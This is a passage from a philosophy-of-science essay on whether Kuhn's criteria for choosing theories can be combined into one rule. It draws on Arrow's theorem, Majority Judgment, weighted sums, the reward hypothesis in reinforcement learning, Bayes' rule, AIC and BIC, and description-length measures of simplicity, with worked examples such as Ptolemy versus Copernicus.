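| Monotonicity | If A is ahead of B or level with it, and one of A's grades goes up, A comes out ahead |
| Completeness | The rule ranks any two theories, possibly as level |
| Transitivity | The ranking contains no circles |
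| Independence | Adding or removing a third theory never changes the order of two others |

Infinitely many rules meet all eight conditions, including every points system that gives more points for a higher grade. Morreau's objection to an unrestricted domain weakens this result less than it weakened Okasha's argument. Boyer-Kassem uses the condition to show that suitable rules exist, so if we drop it, those rules remain suitable and others may become so.

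Boyer-Kassem has two complaints about points. The numbers have no justification, and a mistake about one grade always changes the total. Both complaints show up in the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Boyer-Kassem imagines that an astronomer around 1600 gave these grades, based on Kuhn's description:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |
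| Consistency | Good | Bad |

Suppose Very Good is worth 7 points, Good 5, Fair 3 and Bad 1. Both systems then get 13 points. With the astronomer's opinions unchanged, Copernicus would win if Very Good were worth 8 points, and Ptolemy would win if it were worth 6.

To limit the effect of mistakes, Boyer-Kassem adds a condition called error-proofness. If theory A is ahead of theory B overall, then raising B's grade or lowering A's on a criterion that already favours B should not help B. The condition also guards against bias, since scientists who dislike a theory may exaggerate its faults. No rule can meet all nine conditions, so Boyer-Kassem requires error-proofness only for polarised pairs of theories, where criteria that give one theory a higher grade give the other a lower one. Boyer-Kassem reports, following Balinski and Laraki, that Majority Judgment is then the only remaining rule.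 Balinski and Laraki named this rule and developed it to rank wines and political candidates.

To apply the rule with equal weights, we list each theory's grades from best to worst and take the middle one, the median. We prefer the theory with the higher median. If the medians are the same, we compare the pair of grades on either side of the median, then pairs further out if necessary, and prefer the theory whose grades are higher. If one theory's pair lies inside the other's, we prefer the theory with the closer pair, because its grades are more consistent across the criteria.

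Ptolemy's grades are Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good, Good and Bad. Both medians are Good. Setting the medians aside leaves Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Bad for Copernicus. Ptolemy wins because both his remaining grades fall between Copernicus's two. This comparison uses only the order of the grades.

Now suppose the astronomer thinks simplicity should count double. We write each simplicity grade twice:

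- Ptolemy: Good, Good, Fair, Fair
- Copernicus: Very Good, Very Good, Good, Bad

The astronomer has changed only one weight and none of the grades. The two middle grades are now Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Good for Copernicus. Copernicus's are higher, so he wins.

Majority Judgment is less sensitive to exaggeration than a points system. If an admirer raised Copernicus's grade for simplicity from Very Good to Excellent, Ptolemy would still win with equal weights, whereas under most points systems Copernicus's score would rise. Exaggeration can still change the result when the medians are tied, as they are here. If the admirer instead lowered Ptolemy's grade for simplicity from Fair to Bad, Copernicus would win the tie-break.

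The rule resists errors by ignoring how extreme the outer grades are, but this can produce results that few scientists would accept. Suppose one theory is Bad on accuracy and consistency but Very Good on simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. Its rival is Excellent on accuracy and consistency and Good on the other three. With equal weights, the first theory wins because its median is Very Good and its rival's is Good. Counting accuracy twice reverses the result, but then we have chosen the weight to get the verdict we wanted. Boyer-Kassem also mentions ranking theories by accuracy first and using Majority Judgment only to break ties, which has the drawbacks of making accuracy a dictator.

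Boyer-Kassem allows exceptions to completeness. Scientists deciding which theory to work on usually have to choose one, but a funding body can divide its money. If two theories excel on different criteria, the funding body could set aside the ranking and fund both.

### What a common grade assumes

Majority Judgment treats a grade the same whichever criterion it comes from, apart from the weights. If simplicity and accuracy have equal weight, a theory that is Very Good on simplicity and Good on accuracy does as well as one with the two grades reversed. This requires us to compare levels of different criteria. Okasha thought such comparisons sounded even odder than comparisons of differences, and gave the example "the accuracy of *T*1 is less than the simplicity of *T*2". Grading avoids Arrow's theorem because it assumes that scientists can compare levels in this way.

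The assumption can change which theory wins. Suppose a second astronomer agrees with the first about everything except how serious it is to contradict accepted physics, and gives Copernicus a Fair for consistency instead of a Bad. Ptolemy is still ahead on consistency, Copernicus is ahead on simplicity, and they are level on accuracy. But Copernicus's grades are now Very Good, Good and Fair against Ptolemy's Good, Good and Fair, so Copernicus wins. The astronomers could argue about whether the conflict with physics deserves a Bad or a Fair, but it's hard to see what would make either of them right.

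The same problem arises between people. Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that combined grades can reflect a group's opinion if everyone is known to use the same thresholds for awarding each grade. Otherwise, the combined grades are often unreliable, and under certain conditions Arrow's theorem applies again.

The meaning of a grade also seems to depend on the other grades on offer. In *Do Grades Have Absolute Meaning?*, Delemazure, Brunetti and colleagues asked 1,955 people in an online experiment to grade candidates for the French presidency using Majority Judgment. Participants used scales with different numbers of grades, which significantly affected the grades candidates received. The researchers conclude that grades have no absolute meaning. Scientists trained in the same field may have firmer standards than people grading politicians. But they would also have to match their standards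 for accuracy with their standards for simplicity, which the experiment didn't test and which is probably harder.

### Combining the grades of several scientists

A funding body usually has several reviewers as well as several criteria. It could combine each reviewer's grades into an overall grade for a theory and then take the median of the overall grades, or it could take the median grade on each criterion and then combine those medians. Boyer-Kassem shows that the two procedures can give different results, using an example with three scientists and three equally weighted criteria, here called accuracy, simplicity and scope.

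| Theory and criterion | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accuracy | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| A, simplicity | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| A, scope | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| **A, median for the scientist** | Good | Good | Fair | |
| B, accuracy | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| B, simplicity | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| B, scope | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
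| **B, median for the scientist** | Good | Fair | Fair | |

If we first combine each scientist's grades, two of the three scientists grade A as Good overall and only one grades B as Good, so A wins with a Good to B's Fair. If we first combine the grades on each criterion, A is Good on one criterion and B is Good on two, so B wins. If we pool all nine grades for each theory, both have four Goods and five Fairs, so they tie.

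A points system would avoid this problem, because an average of averages is the same in either order when the weights are equal. Here the two theories would tie. Medians are less sensitive to single errors, but whoever uses them has to decide what to combine first.

Boyer-Kassem recommends starting with the scientists in most cases, since they can then use their own criteria, meanings and weights. Starting with the criteria makes sense only if everyone understands each criterion the same way. A funding body can come close to this shared understanding by printing definitions on its review form. It then gets a collective grade for each criterion, which it can use to explain its decision to applicants.

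### Many acceptable rules again

Okasha concludes that avoiding Arrow's theorem leads back to Kuhn's view that no single rule for choosing theories is uniquely right, because a great many rules meet Arrow's conditions once scores can be compared between criteria. Economists have found further conditions that single out particular rules, such as adding up everyone's welfare or judging a society by its worst-off member. Okasha doubts that the corresponding conditions would be defensible for theories. Judging a theory by the criterion on which it does worst, for example, would have counted against Copernicus however simple his system was.

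The product of error and parameters is one of many rules that a change of units does not affect. Someone who cares more about accuracy can raise the error to a power before multiplying, so that the loss is errorᵃ × parameters, and the rule is still unaffected by a change of units for every positive value of *a*. With *a* = 1, the losses are 200 for A and 140 for B, so B wins. With *a* = 3, they are 20,000 and 27,440, so A wins. The ranking reverses when *a* is a little over 2. Like the weight in the sum, the exponent sets how much error counts relative to parameters, and neither Arrow's conditions nor the scales determine its value.

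Boyer-Kassem gets further than this, because the conditions for Majority Judgment leave only one way to combine grades once the weights are fixed. In the slides *Improving Kuhn's Account of Theory Choice with Ordinal Epistemic Scales*, Boyer-Kassem (2025) announces that "Kuhn has been completed", but adds that the argument takes the weights as given and so doesn't contradict Kuhn's claim that there is no unique algorithm. A funding body that adopted Majority Judgment would still have to decide whether simplicity counts once or twice, and in the astronomer's case the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus depends on that weighting.

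## When several criteria can be written as one number

Suppose an astronomer gives simplicity double weight and ranks every theory of the planets accordingly. A single function might express that ranking, but we would still have to ask whose ranking the function should express. Kuhn's argument concerns this question, because he denied only that all scientists had to share one algorithm. A proof that one person's consistent judgments fit into a single function would therefore not refute him.

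### Turning a ranking into numbers

A ranking of finitely many theories can be written as numbers if and only if it is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). To get the numbers, we give each theory one point for every theory it equals or beats, including itself. An astronomer who ranks Brahe's system first, Copernicus's second and Ptolemy's third gives them 3, 2 and 1 points. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state this result for any finite set of options.

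This result is weaker than it sounds because the points only record the astronomer's existing ranking of the three theories, and 100, 2 and 1 would record it just as well. The points don't show where a fourth theory would rank. A funding body needs a formula it can use to judge a proposal nobody has ranked yet from its scores.

Some complete and transitive rankings of infinitely many options cannot be written as a single numerical score. The standard example is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. It ranks theories by accuracy first and uses simplicity only to break ties. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces the example to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954.

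To see why it has none, suppose that accuracy and simplicity can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that some function represents the ranking. At each level of accuracy, the function must give the simplest theory a higher number than the least simple one, so there is an interval between them. Intervals for different levels never overlap, because even the least simple theory at a higher level of accuracy beats the simplest one at a lower level. Each interval contains a fraction, so every level of accuracy would have its own fraction. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

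In practice, scientists measure accuracy with limited precision. If accuracy comes in steps of 0.01, the sum 101 × accuracy + simplicity gives the lexicographic ranking, because one step of accuracy adds 1.01 and simplicity adds at most 1. With steps of 0.001, the weight on accuracy must exceed 1,000. A scientist who switched to a more precise instrument would therefore have to change the formula, even if her priorities stayed the same.

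A list of yes-or-no criteria, applied in a fixed order, can also express a ranking. The economist Michael Mandler shows that such a list can represent any preference, including some that no numerical function can, though the list may have to be infinitely long.

### Rankings with gaps

A scientist may think that neither of two theories, A and B, is better without thinking that they are equal. We can test this by asking her to compare B with a slightly more accurate version of A. If she thought A and B were exactly equal, she would have to prefer the improved A. If she still can't choose, she did not think they were equal, and her ranking is incomplete.

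One function can't represent a gap, because it always scores one theory higher or scores the two equally. A set of functions can, if we count one theory as better only when every function in the set gives it the higher number. Suppose a scientist comparing the three imaginary theories scored earlier is sure only that the weight on accuracy, *w*, should be between 0.6 and 0.8. Theory B dominates C, and A beats C whenever *w* is above 0.4, so she ranks both A and B above C. But A beats B only when *w* is above about 0.71, which is inside her range, so she has a gap between A and B. If new measurements raise A's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.92, that threshold falls to about 0.69, which is still inside her range, so the gap remains.

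A set of functions can also describe a community, with one function for each member. The community then ranks one theory above another only if all its members do, so it can leave some pairs of theories unranked even if every member ranks them all. This is close to Kuhn's picture of science, and averaging the members' weights would distort that picture. If one member sets *w* at 0.6 and another at 0.8, the average is 0.7, which gives B a score of 0.73 and A a score of 0.72. The community would appear to have chosen B, although one of its two members prefers A.

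### What a weighted sum cannot select

Even when a single function exists, it may not be a weighted sum. Consider three more imaginary theories.

| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Weighted total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | *w* | 0 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 0 |

No theory dominates another here. A scientist might well prefer E, since D is extremely complicated and F predicts nothing. But E's total is 0.45 at every weight, while either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so D or F always scores higher. Anyone trying to infer the weights of a scientist who chose E would find that none fit.

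On a graph of accuracy against simplicity, E lies below the straight line that joins D and F. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no weighted sum favours an option in such a position, even if no other option dominates it. If E had scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would have been above the line and won for any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55.

Ranking each theory by the lower of its two scores favors E. Multiplying the two scores also favors E, which gets about 0.2 while D and F get 0. Both rules give each theory one number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against other objective functions. A drawback of the first rule is that it would prefer a theory that scored 0.46 on both criteria to one that scored 0.45 on accuracy and 1 on simplicity.

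Passing over E may be a mistake for some purposes and not for others. A funding body that supports many projects could put half its money into projects like D and half into projects like F. This mix would average 0.5 on each criterion, which is better than E's 0.45. But an astronomer who needs one theory to calculate tonight's positions does not benefit from that average.

### Whether every goal reduces to a reward

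Computer scientists have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns to maximise the total. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts and memory to recall where it hid them. They say a single reward can represent many kinds of goal, including "weighted combinations of objectives".

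Even if Silver and colleagues are right, their proposal would not settle how to choose theories. They argue that many different rewards could produce similar abilities, so general intelligence may not depend much on which reward a designer picks. But a system rewarded for accuracy and another rewarded for simplicity might both learn to do algebra and run experiments, and still choose different theories.

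Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is not enough, partly because weighted sums are limited and partly because lexicographic priorities cannot be written as one number. The dip in the graph is a stronger argument for this when a system collects its reward step by step. Otherwise it seems a poor one, since the lowest-score rule also produces a single number.

Suppose a research system can choose between two pairs of projects. In the contrasting pair, one project scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on simplicity, and the other scores the reverse. In the compromise pair, both projects score 0.45 on each criterion. The contrasting pair totals 1 on each criterion and the compromise pair totals 0.9, so a designer who wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible prefers the contrasting pair. But if the designer rewards each project by its lower score, the contrasting pair receives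 a total reward of 0 and the compromise pair receives 0.9. To make the system favor the contrasting pair, the designer has to wait until both projects are finished to give the reward, or let each project's reward depend on earlier projects.

Vamplew and colleagues would instead give the system a separate reward for each objective and have it learn good behaviour for many possible trade-offs. People could then change the weights without retraining the system and, when a decision turned out badly, could see which objective it had sacrificed. But somebody still has to pick a trade-off before the system acts. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a result by Miura that separate rewards can't express every goal either.

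*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact answer. The hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward. The paper works out which conditions, or axioms, a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without accepting or rejecting it.

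The preferences are over histories, which are records of everything a system has observed and done, and over lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. The table pairs each axiom with a preference about research that would violate it.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two lotteries, perhaps as equal | Finding neither of two results better, without finding them equal |
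| Transitivity | The preferences contain no circles | Ranking three results by majority of criteria, when this gives a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes their order | Capping the average risk of a research programme |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance, however small, of publishing fabricated data |
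| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step to the start of two histories can weaken the preference between them but never reverse it | Wanting a second measurement to use a different instrument from the first |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person whose preferences satisfy them can give every history a number and will always prefer the lottery with the higher expected number. The reward for a step is then how much the step raises that number. But calculating the reward may require remembering the whole history. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

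The case of the two instruments breaks the fifth axiom because the better second step depends on the first. After using a thermometer, the scientist prefers to use a spectrometer next, and vice versa. No fixed reward for using each instrument can produce both preferences. The designer can easily fix this by adding the list of instruments already used to what the system observes at each step.

The cap on risk is harder to deal with. Suppose a laboratory allows an average accident risk of at most 5 percent. Programme A has a scientific value of 4 and a risk of 5 percent, while programme B has a value of 10 and a risk of 9 percent. The laboratory prefers A, because B breaks the cap. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen programme goes ahead. The risks fall to 2.5 and 4.5 percent, both within the cap, and the expected values are 2 and 5. The laboratory therefore switches to B, and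 this switch violates independence.

A defender of the axioms can say that the laboratory is confused and should decide how much scientific value would justify one more percentage point of risk. That may be good advice, but to follow it the laboratory would have to change its goal to one that a reward can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point in discussing completeness and continuity, that a reward can express only goals that leave no options incomparable and no values incommensurable, and that designers should know what they give up when they write a reward.

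Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate system receives the reward. Their theorem takes the designer's preferences as given. Two designers who weight accuracy at 0.6 and 0.8 can both satisfy all five axioms, but they will write different rewards. If they rank theories only where they agree, their joint preferences violate completeness. The preferences of a larger group that votes by majority can violate transitivity. The theorem therefore shows that each consistent scientist's preferences can be written as a reward, which Kuhn could accept, but it doesn't show this for the community's preferences.

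Designers often write a weighted sum and then check how the weight affects the ranking. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of systems that search for information to answer questions. Its reward is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one, because the bonus can't exceed 0.25. But an answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus gets 0.85, and beats one that scores 0.8 with no bonus. The researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often each one reversed the order of two answers. This is a sensible test, but somebody still has to judge how many reversals are acceptable.

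### Two proposals from 2026

Two papers from 2026 on AI systems that do research take different approaches to scoring science. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes scientific inquiry as a policy for choosing the next test, such as an experiment, a simulation or an attempted proof. The policy maximises the expected total value of its tests over time, and the value of one test is

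α × prediction + β × causality + η × explanation + ρ × novelty + ζ × information − λ × cost − κ × risk.

Each of the first five terms is an improvement that the test brings. The causality term, for example, is how much the test clarifies what would happen if someone intervened. The Greek letters are weights. Li leaves their values open and calls the formula schematic. The formula is useful for comparing research systems by what they optimise. Li says that specialised models mainly optimise for prediction, while automated laboratories optimise for information.

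As an objective for science, the formula does not solve Kuhn's problem, because two laboratories could accept all seven terms, weight them differently, and run different experiments. The list of terms is not settled either. Later in the same paper, Li gives a second weighted sum for scoring hypotheses, which drops explanation and risk and adds penalties for complexity and for claiming more than the evidence supports.

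Some of the terms are also hard to measure. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds no consensus on what novelty means as a measurable property of research. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) reports that reviewers' novelty scores are heavily confounded with quality, so a sum that used those scores would partly count quality twice, once under prediction or explanation and again under novelty.

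Li is more cautious about single scores elsewhere in the paper. Bodies of evidence can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, since a formal proof and a laboratory replication each support claims that the other does not. Li allows a single number as a diagnostic for audits but warns against treating it as a universal theory of evidence. In a simulation that compares ways of doing AI research, Li also declines to rank them when a field's goal is too unclear. Li chose the cut-off for "too unclear" only as an illustration.

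King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that evaluators should report the qualities of an AI research system separately, because "a single score would conceal consequential trade-offs". A system might be highly autonomous but weak at science, or good at science but unsafe. King lists nine dimensions: correctness, novelty, autonomy, generality, efficiency, reproducibility, explanation, safety and significance.

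*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for discoveries in data, illustrates the worry. It gives a weight of 0.60 to a system's best discovery and 0.20 to its second, and the rest of the score comes from bonuses. Before bonuses, a system with one discovery of quality 90 gets 54 points, and a system with two discoveries of quality 70 gets 56. If the weights were 0.70 and 0.10, the first system would win by 63 to 56. The designers say their weights put quality before quantity, but both sets of weights fit that description. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that the result depended on the choice of weights.

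Reporting each criterion separately lets readers apply their own weights, but it seldom produces a winner. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of King's nine dimensions, and the dimensions were independent, one system would lead on all nine in only one of every 256 comparisons on average. Real dimensions are probably positively correlated, which would make this more common, but in most comparisons neither system would lead on all nine.

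Li and King disagree less than they seem to, because Li's formula is for scoring a possible test and King's list is for scoring a whole system. An evaluator can publish nine separate scores for a system, but a laboratory with one free robot has to choose which experiment to run first. For that choice, King also recommends maximising a single expected utility, which may combine prediction, the power to tell models apart, and economic value, though King doubts that "a simple scalar reward" can represent all the consequences of an experiment.

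Li and King differ over safety. In Li's sum, a large enough gain in prediction can make up for any amount of risk. King says that a system that gets a correct result by violating safety constraints has failed, so no gain can make up for a violation. If King means this to apply to even a tiny chance of a violation, the preference breaks the continuity axiom and no reward can express it. Every working laboratory accepts some small chance of an accident, so it has to specify how much risk it will accept for a given gain.

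## Bayes' rule, model selection and measures of simplicity

Anyone who writes a weighted sum for judging theories has to choose the weights. A few formulas come with an argument for their weights, and the best known is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes. It needs two numbers for each theory. The prior probability, P(*T*), is how probable the theory was before some new evidence *E* came in. The likelihood, P(*E* | *T*), is how probable that evidence would be if the theory were true. Bayes' rule ranks theories by

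P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking as it was:

log P(*T*) + log P(*E* | *T*).

When Bayes' rule is written in logarithms, the log prior and the log likelihood each have a weight of 1, and the laws of probability don't allow any other. A scientist who doubled the weight on the log likelihood would be counting the same experiment twice.

Bayes' rule escapes Arrow's theorem because probabilities carry more information than rankings. Okasha points out that many other formulas would escape it too, but anyone who prefers one of them has to answer the Bayesians' arguments for theirs. So a scientist who has both numbers has a good reason to combine them by Bayes' rule, but the numbers are hard to get.

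### One rule and two verdicts

Suppose two chemists are comparing an old theory with a new one. They agree that a recent experimental result had a probability of 0.1 if the old theory is true and 0.4 if the new one is. They disagree about how plausible the theories were before the result.

| Chemist and theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chemist, old theory | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −2.41 |
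| First chemist, new theory | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| Second chemist, old theory | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Second chemist, new theory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −1.83 |

Both chemists started out preferring the old theory, the first by odds of 9 to 1 and the second by 3 to 2. The result favours the new theory by 4 to 1. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the second chemist now prefers the new theory while the first still prefers the old one.

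The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, used this feature of the rule to bring Kuhn's and Hempel's views closer together. Kuhn had granted, for the sake of argument, that each scientist might choose theories with a Bayesian algorithm, and asked whether all scientists use the same one. Salmon answered that they could all use the same one and still disagree, because they put different probabilities into it. He called such algorithms trivial, and thought the important part was the scientific judgment that supplies the probabilities.

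### Which of Kuhn's values the priors can hold

Salmon thought that a prior records how plausible a theory looks to an experienced scientist before a given test, and that several of Kuhn's values affect the prior. A theory that contradicts itself gets a prior of zero, and one that contradicts accepted theories gets a low prior. Simplicity usually raises the prior, but specialists have to judge how much simplicity suits their subject. Salmon cites a psychologist who criticised Freud's theory of slips of the tongue for being too simple. The psychologist's six-year-old daughter once asked for help cutting up her "meef", and she had probably merged "meat" and "beef" with no hidden meaning.

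Fruitfulness can support a theory in more than one way. Scientists find it hard to believe that a theory could unify many facts by luck, so unification raises its prior. A theory can also predict something nobody would otherwise expect, as the wave theory of light does when it predicts a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow. The less probable the evidence would have been without the theory, the more strongly it supports the theory when observed.

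As Salmon himself says, scope does not fit into Bayes' rule. Scope concerns how much a theory tells us, whereas Bayes' rule concerns how likely the theory is to be true, and a theory that tells us more can be less probable. If we ignore some small corrections, Newton's laws imply both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and a good deal more. A set of laws can't be more probable than something it implies, so Newton's laws can never be more probable than Galileo's and Kepler's together, whatever the evidence. A scientist who wanted only the most probable theory would have to reject Newton's laws. Scientists prefer them because they want to know more. Salmon adds that if the evidence were weak, the desire to be right might outweigh the desire to know more. How much risk of error to accept for a more informative theory depends on the weight given to each desire,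 and Bayes' rule does not supply those weights.

The laws of probability also barely constrain the priors. Salmon worries that a scientist could give a hypothesis a low prior because of a hangover, or out of dislike for the person who proposed it, and still obey every law. He proposes treating a prior as an estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind have succeeded. He borrows advice from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who thought experience taught scientists to give serious new hypotheses a fairly low but nonzero prior, and to reserve plenty of probability for the possibility that nobody has yet thought of the right one.

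This would allow priors to be checked against facts, much as McMullin proposed checking the track record of each criterion. But a hypothesis belongs to many kinds at once. Copernicus's theory contradicted accepted physics, and most theories that do this fail. It also explained several coincidences by a single cause, and such theories often do well. An astronomer's estimate would depend on which group he compared it with, and the frequencies don't determine which group he should use.

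### Whether evidence washes the priors out

Bayesians often reply that the priors matter only until enough evidence accumulates. Salmon's example is a coin that may be fair or biased. Suppose the only alternative to a fair coin is one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and we get 63 heads in 100 tosses. This result is about 25 times as probable with the biased coin. Someone who began by thinking a fair coin ten times as probable would now favour bias. Someone who began at a thousand to one would still think the coin fair. If we go on to 500 tosses and get 315 heads, the result is about ten million times as probable with the biased coin, and both people will think the coin biased.

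Anyone can calculate the likelihoods in the coin example. Salmon notes that the priors wash out only if people agree on the likelihoods, and in the Copernican case these were hard to agree on. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, but the best observers could see no shift. Copernicans had to assume that the stars were enormously far away. Their theory then predicted what people saw, but the added assumption needs its own prior. Suppose an astronomer found Copernicus's and Brahe's systems equally plausible at first, and gave the stars one chance in ten of being that distant. Brahe's system predicts no shift without this assumption, because its earth stands still, so it becomes ten times as probable as Copernicus's. Salmon thinks Brahe's system was clearly the best available theory until Newton.

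More observations of the planets would not have settled that contest either. The planets move relative to each other in the same way in both systems, so any observation of their positions is equally probable on both and leaves the ratio of the systems' probabilities at its prior value. Galileo's discovery that Venus has a full range of phases, like the moon's, ruled out Ptolemy's system but not these two, which both predicted it.

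Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, objects that the theorems that guarantee agreement assume the set of possible models stays fixed while the data keep growing. In practice, many sciences take decades to plan a new experiment while new models appear every day, so there is no guarantee that the data will have outweighed the priors by the time anyone uses the model. The problem is worse for a funding body, which has to compare proposals before most of the evidence exists.

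Bayes' rule also doesn't give each theory its own score. To calculate a theory's probability, we need to know how probable the evidence would be if every known theory were false and one that nobody has thought of were true. Salmon says that estimating this would mean guessing the future history of science. He therefore compares theories two at a time, so that the unknown quantity cancels out. This ranks the known theories but doesn't show whether the best of them is probable.

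### Two formulas for fit and simplicity

Statisticians have gone further than philosophers in deriving a weight for simplicity. They often have to choose between families of curves, such as all straight lines or all parabolas. They first find the curve in each family that makes the data most probable, then subtract something for each adjustable parameter to guard against overfitting. If *L* is the likelihood of the best curve, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the number of data points, the two best-known formulas are

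AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*.

Hirotugu Akaike proposed the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1973, and Gideon Schwarz proposed the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. Both are losses, so a lower score is better.

Suppose we have 100 data points. To fit a straight line, we have to estimate its slope, its height and the size of the measurement errors, which makes three parameters. A curve with a squared term has four and fits slightly better.

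| Model | Parameters | ln *L* | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | −42 | 90 | 97.8 |
| Curve | 4 | −40.5 | 89 | 99.4 |

The curve scores better on AIC, and the line scores better on BIC. The curve's extra parameter improves the fit term by 3 points, which is more than AIC's penalty of 2 points per parameter. BIC's penalty with 100 data points is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is more than the improvement in fit. With a million data points, BIC's penalty would rise to 13.8, while AIC's would still be 2.

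The penalties differ because the formulas serve different purposes. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. A model usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data, and Akaike showed that under suitable conditions ln *L* overstates the fit to new data by about *k* on average. Subtracting *k* corrects for this, and multiplying by −2 gives the formula above.

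BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of whole families, based on how probable the data are on average over all the values each family's parameters might have had. Suppose the curve's extra parameter could have taken ten equally plausible values, and only one of them fits the data. The average for the family is then only about a tenth of the probability that its best member gives the data. BIC therefore favours the simpler family even if both families have the same prior, so simplicity doesn't have to enter through the prior, contrary to what Salmon assumed.

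AIC and BIC also lead to different mistakes. If the truth is a straight line and we have plenty of data, AIC will select the curve about 16 percent of the time. BIC will do so about 3 percent of the time with 100 points, and less often as the data grow. But if the truth is more complicated than any model on the list, the model AIC selects usually predicts better, because AIC accepts a helpful parameter on weaker evidence.

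This is an exception to Kuhn's picture. Someone who wants good predictions has a reason, independent of taste or temperament, to set the penalty at 2 points per parameter, and a colleague who set it at 10 would be making a mistake. Okasha mentions sophisticated arguments that Akaike's formula is uniquely correct, and leaves open whether they succeed. Judging by the example above, they can succeed only relative to a goal. A scientist who wants to predict the next measurement should choose the curve, while one who wants to know which family the true law belongs to has reason to choose the line.

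Both formulas also cover a small part of what Kuhn discussed. They balance fit against the number of parameters and ignore consistency with other theories. They also require a way of counting parameters that everyone accepts, and the count can depend on how we write the theory. For example, we can pack a slope of 2.15 and a height of 7.48 into the single number 215,748. Nobody would be tempted to do this when comparing lines and parabolas written in the usual way, but two theories with quite different mathematics may have no shared standard form in which to count their parameters.

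### Simplicity as length

A more general measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are simple because a short computer program can print them. A thousand random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence its Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

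Length seems to give accuracy and simplicity the common unit they lacked. We can write down the theory and a correction for everything it gets wrong, then count the symbols. The total will be large if the theory is too simple, because it needs many corrections, or too complicated, because the theory itself is long. Ranking theories by this total matches Bayes' rule if we halve a theory's prior for every extra binary digit in its description.

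The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. In a language that has both words, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", but it predicts that emeralds first seen after the date will be blue.

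We can shorten any theory to Ξ = 0 by collecting all its equations on one side and calling the result Ξ (the Greek letter xi). Kolmogorov's measure has a partial defence against such rewriting, because changing the language changes every description length by at most a fixed amount. That helps if the data grow without limit, but not when we compare two particular theories on a fixed body of data. If one theory takes 100 symbols and its rival 120, and a change of language can add or remove 50, either could be shorter.

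### Scorzato's case for two values

Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, argues that rewriting a theory's laws as Ξ = 0 doesn't make the theory simple, because a scientific theory must also specify what we can measure. The paper's example is a ball moving chaotically on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. Suitable coordinates make the ball's law of motion trivially short. But a narrow range of positions splits into at least three separate ranges after a few bounces, so nobody could report a measurement in those coordinates as a single value with a single margin of error.

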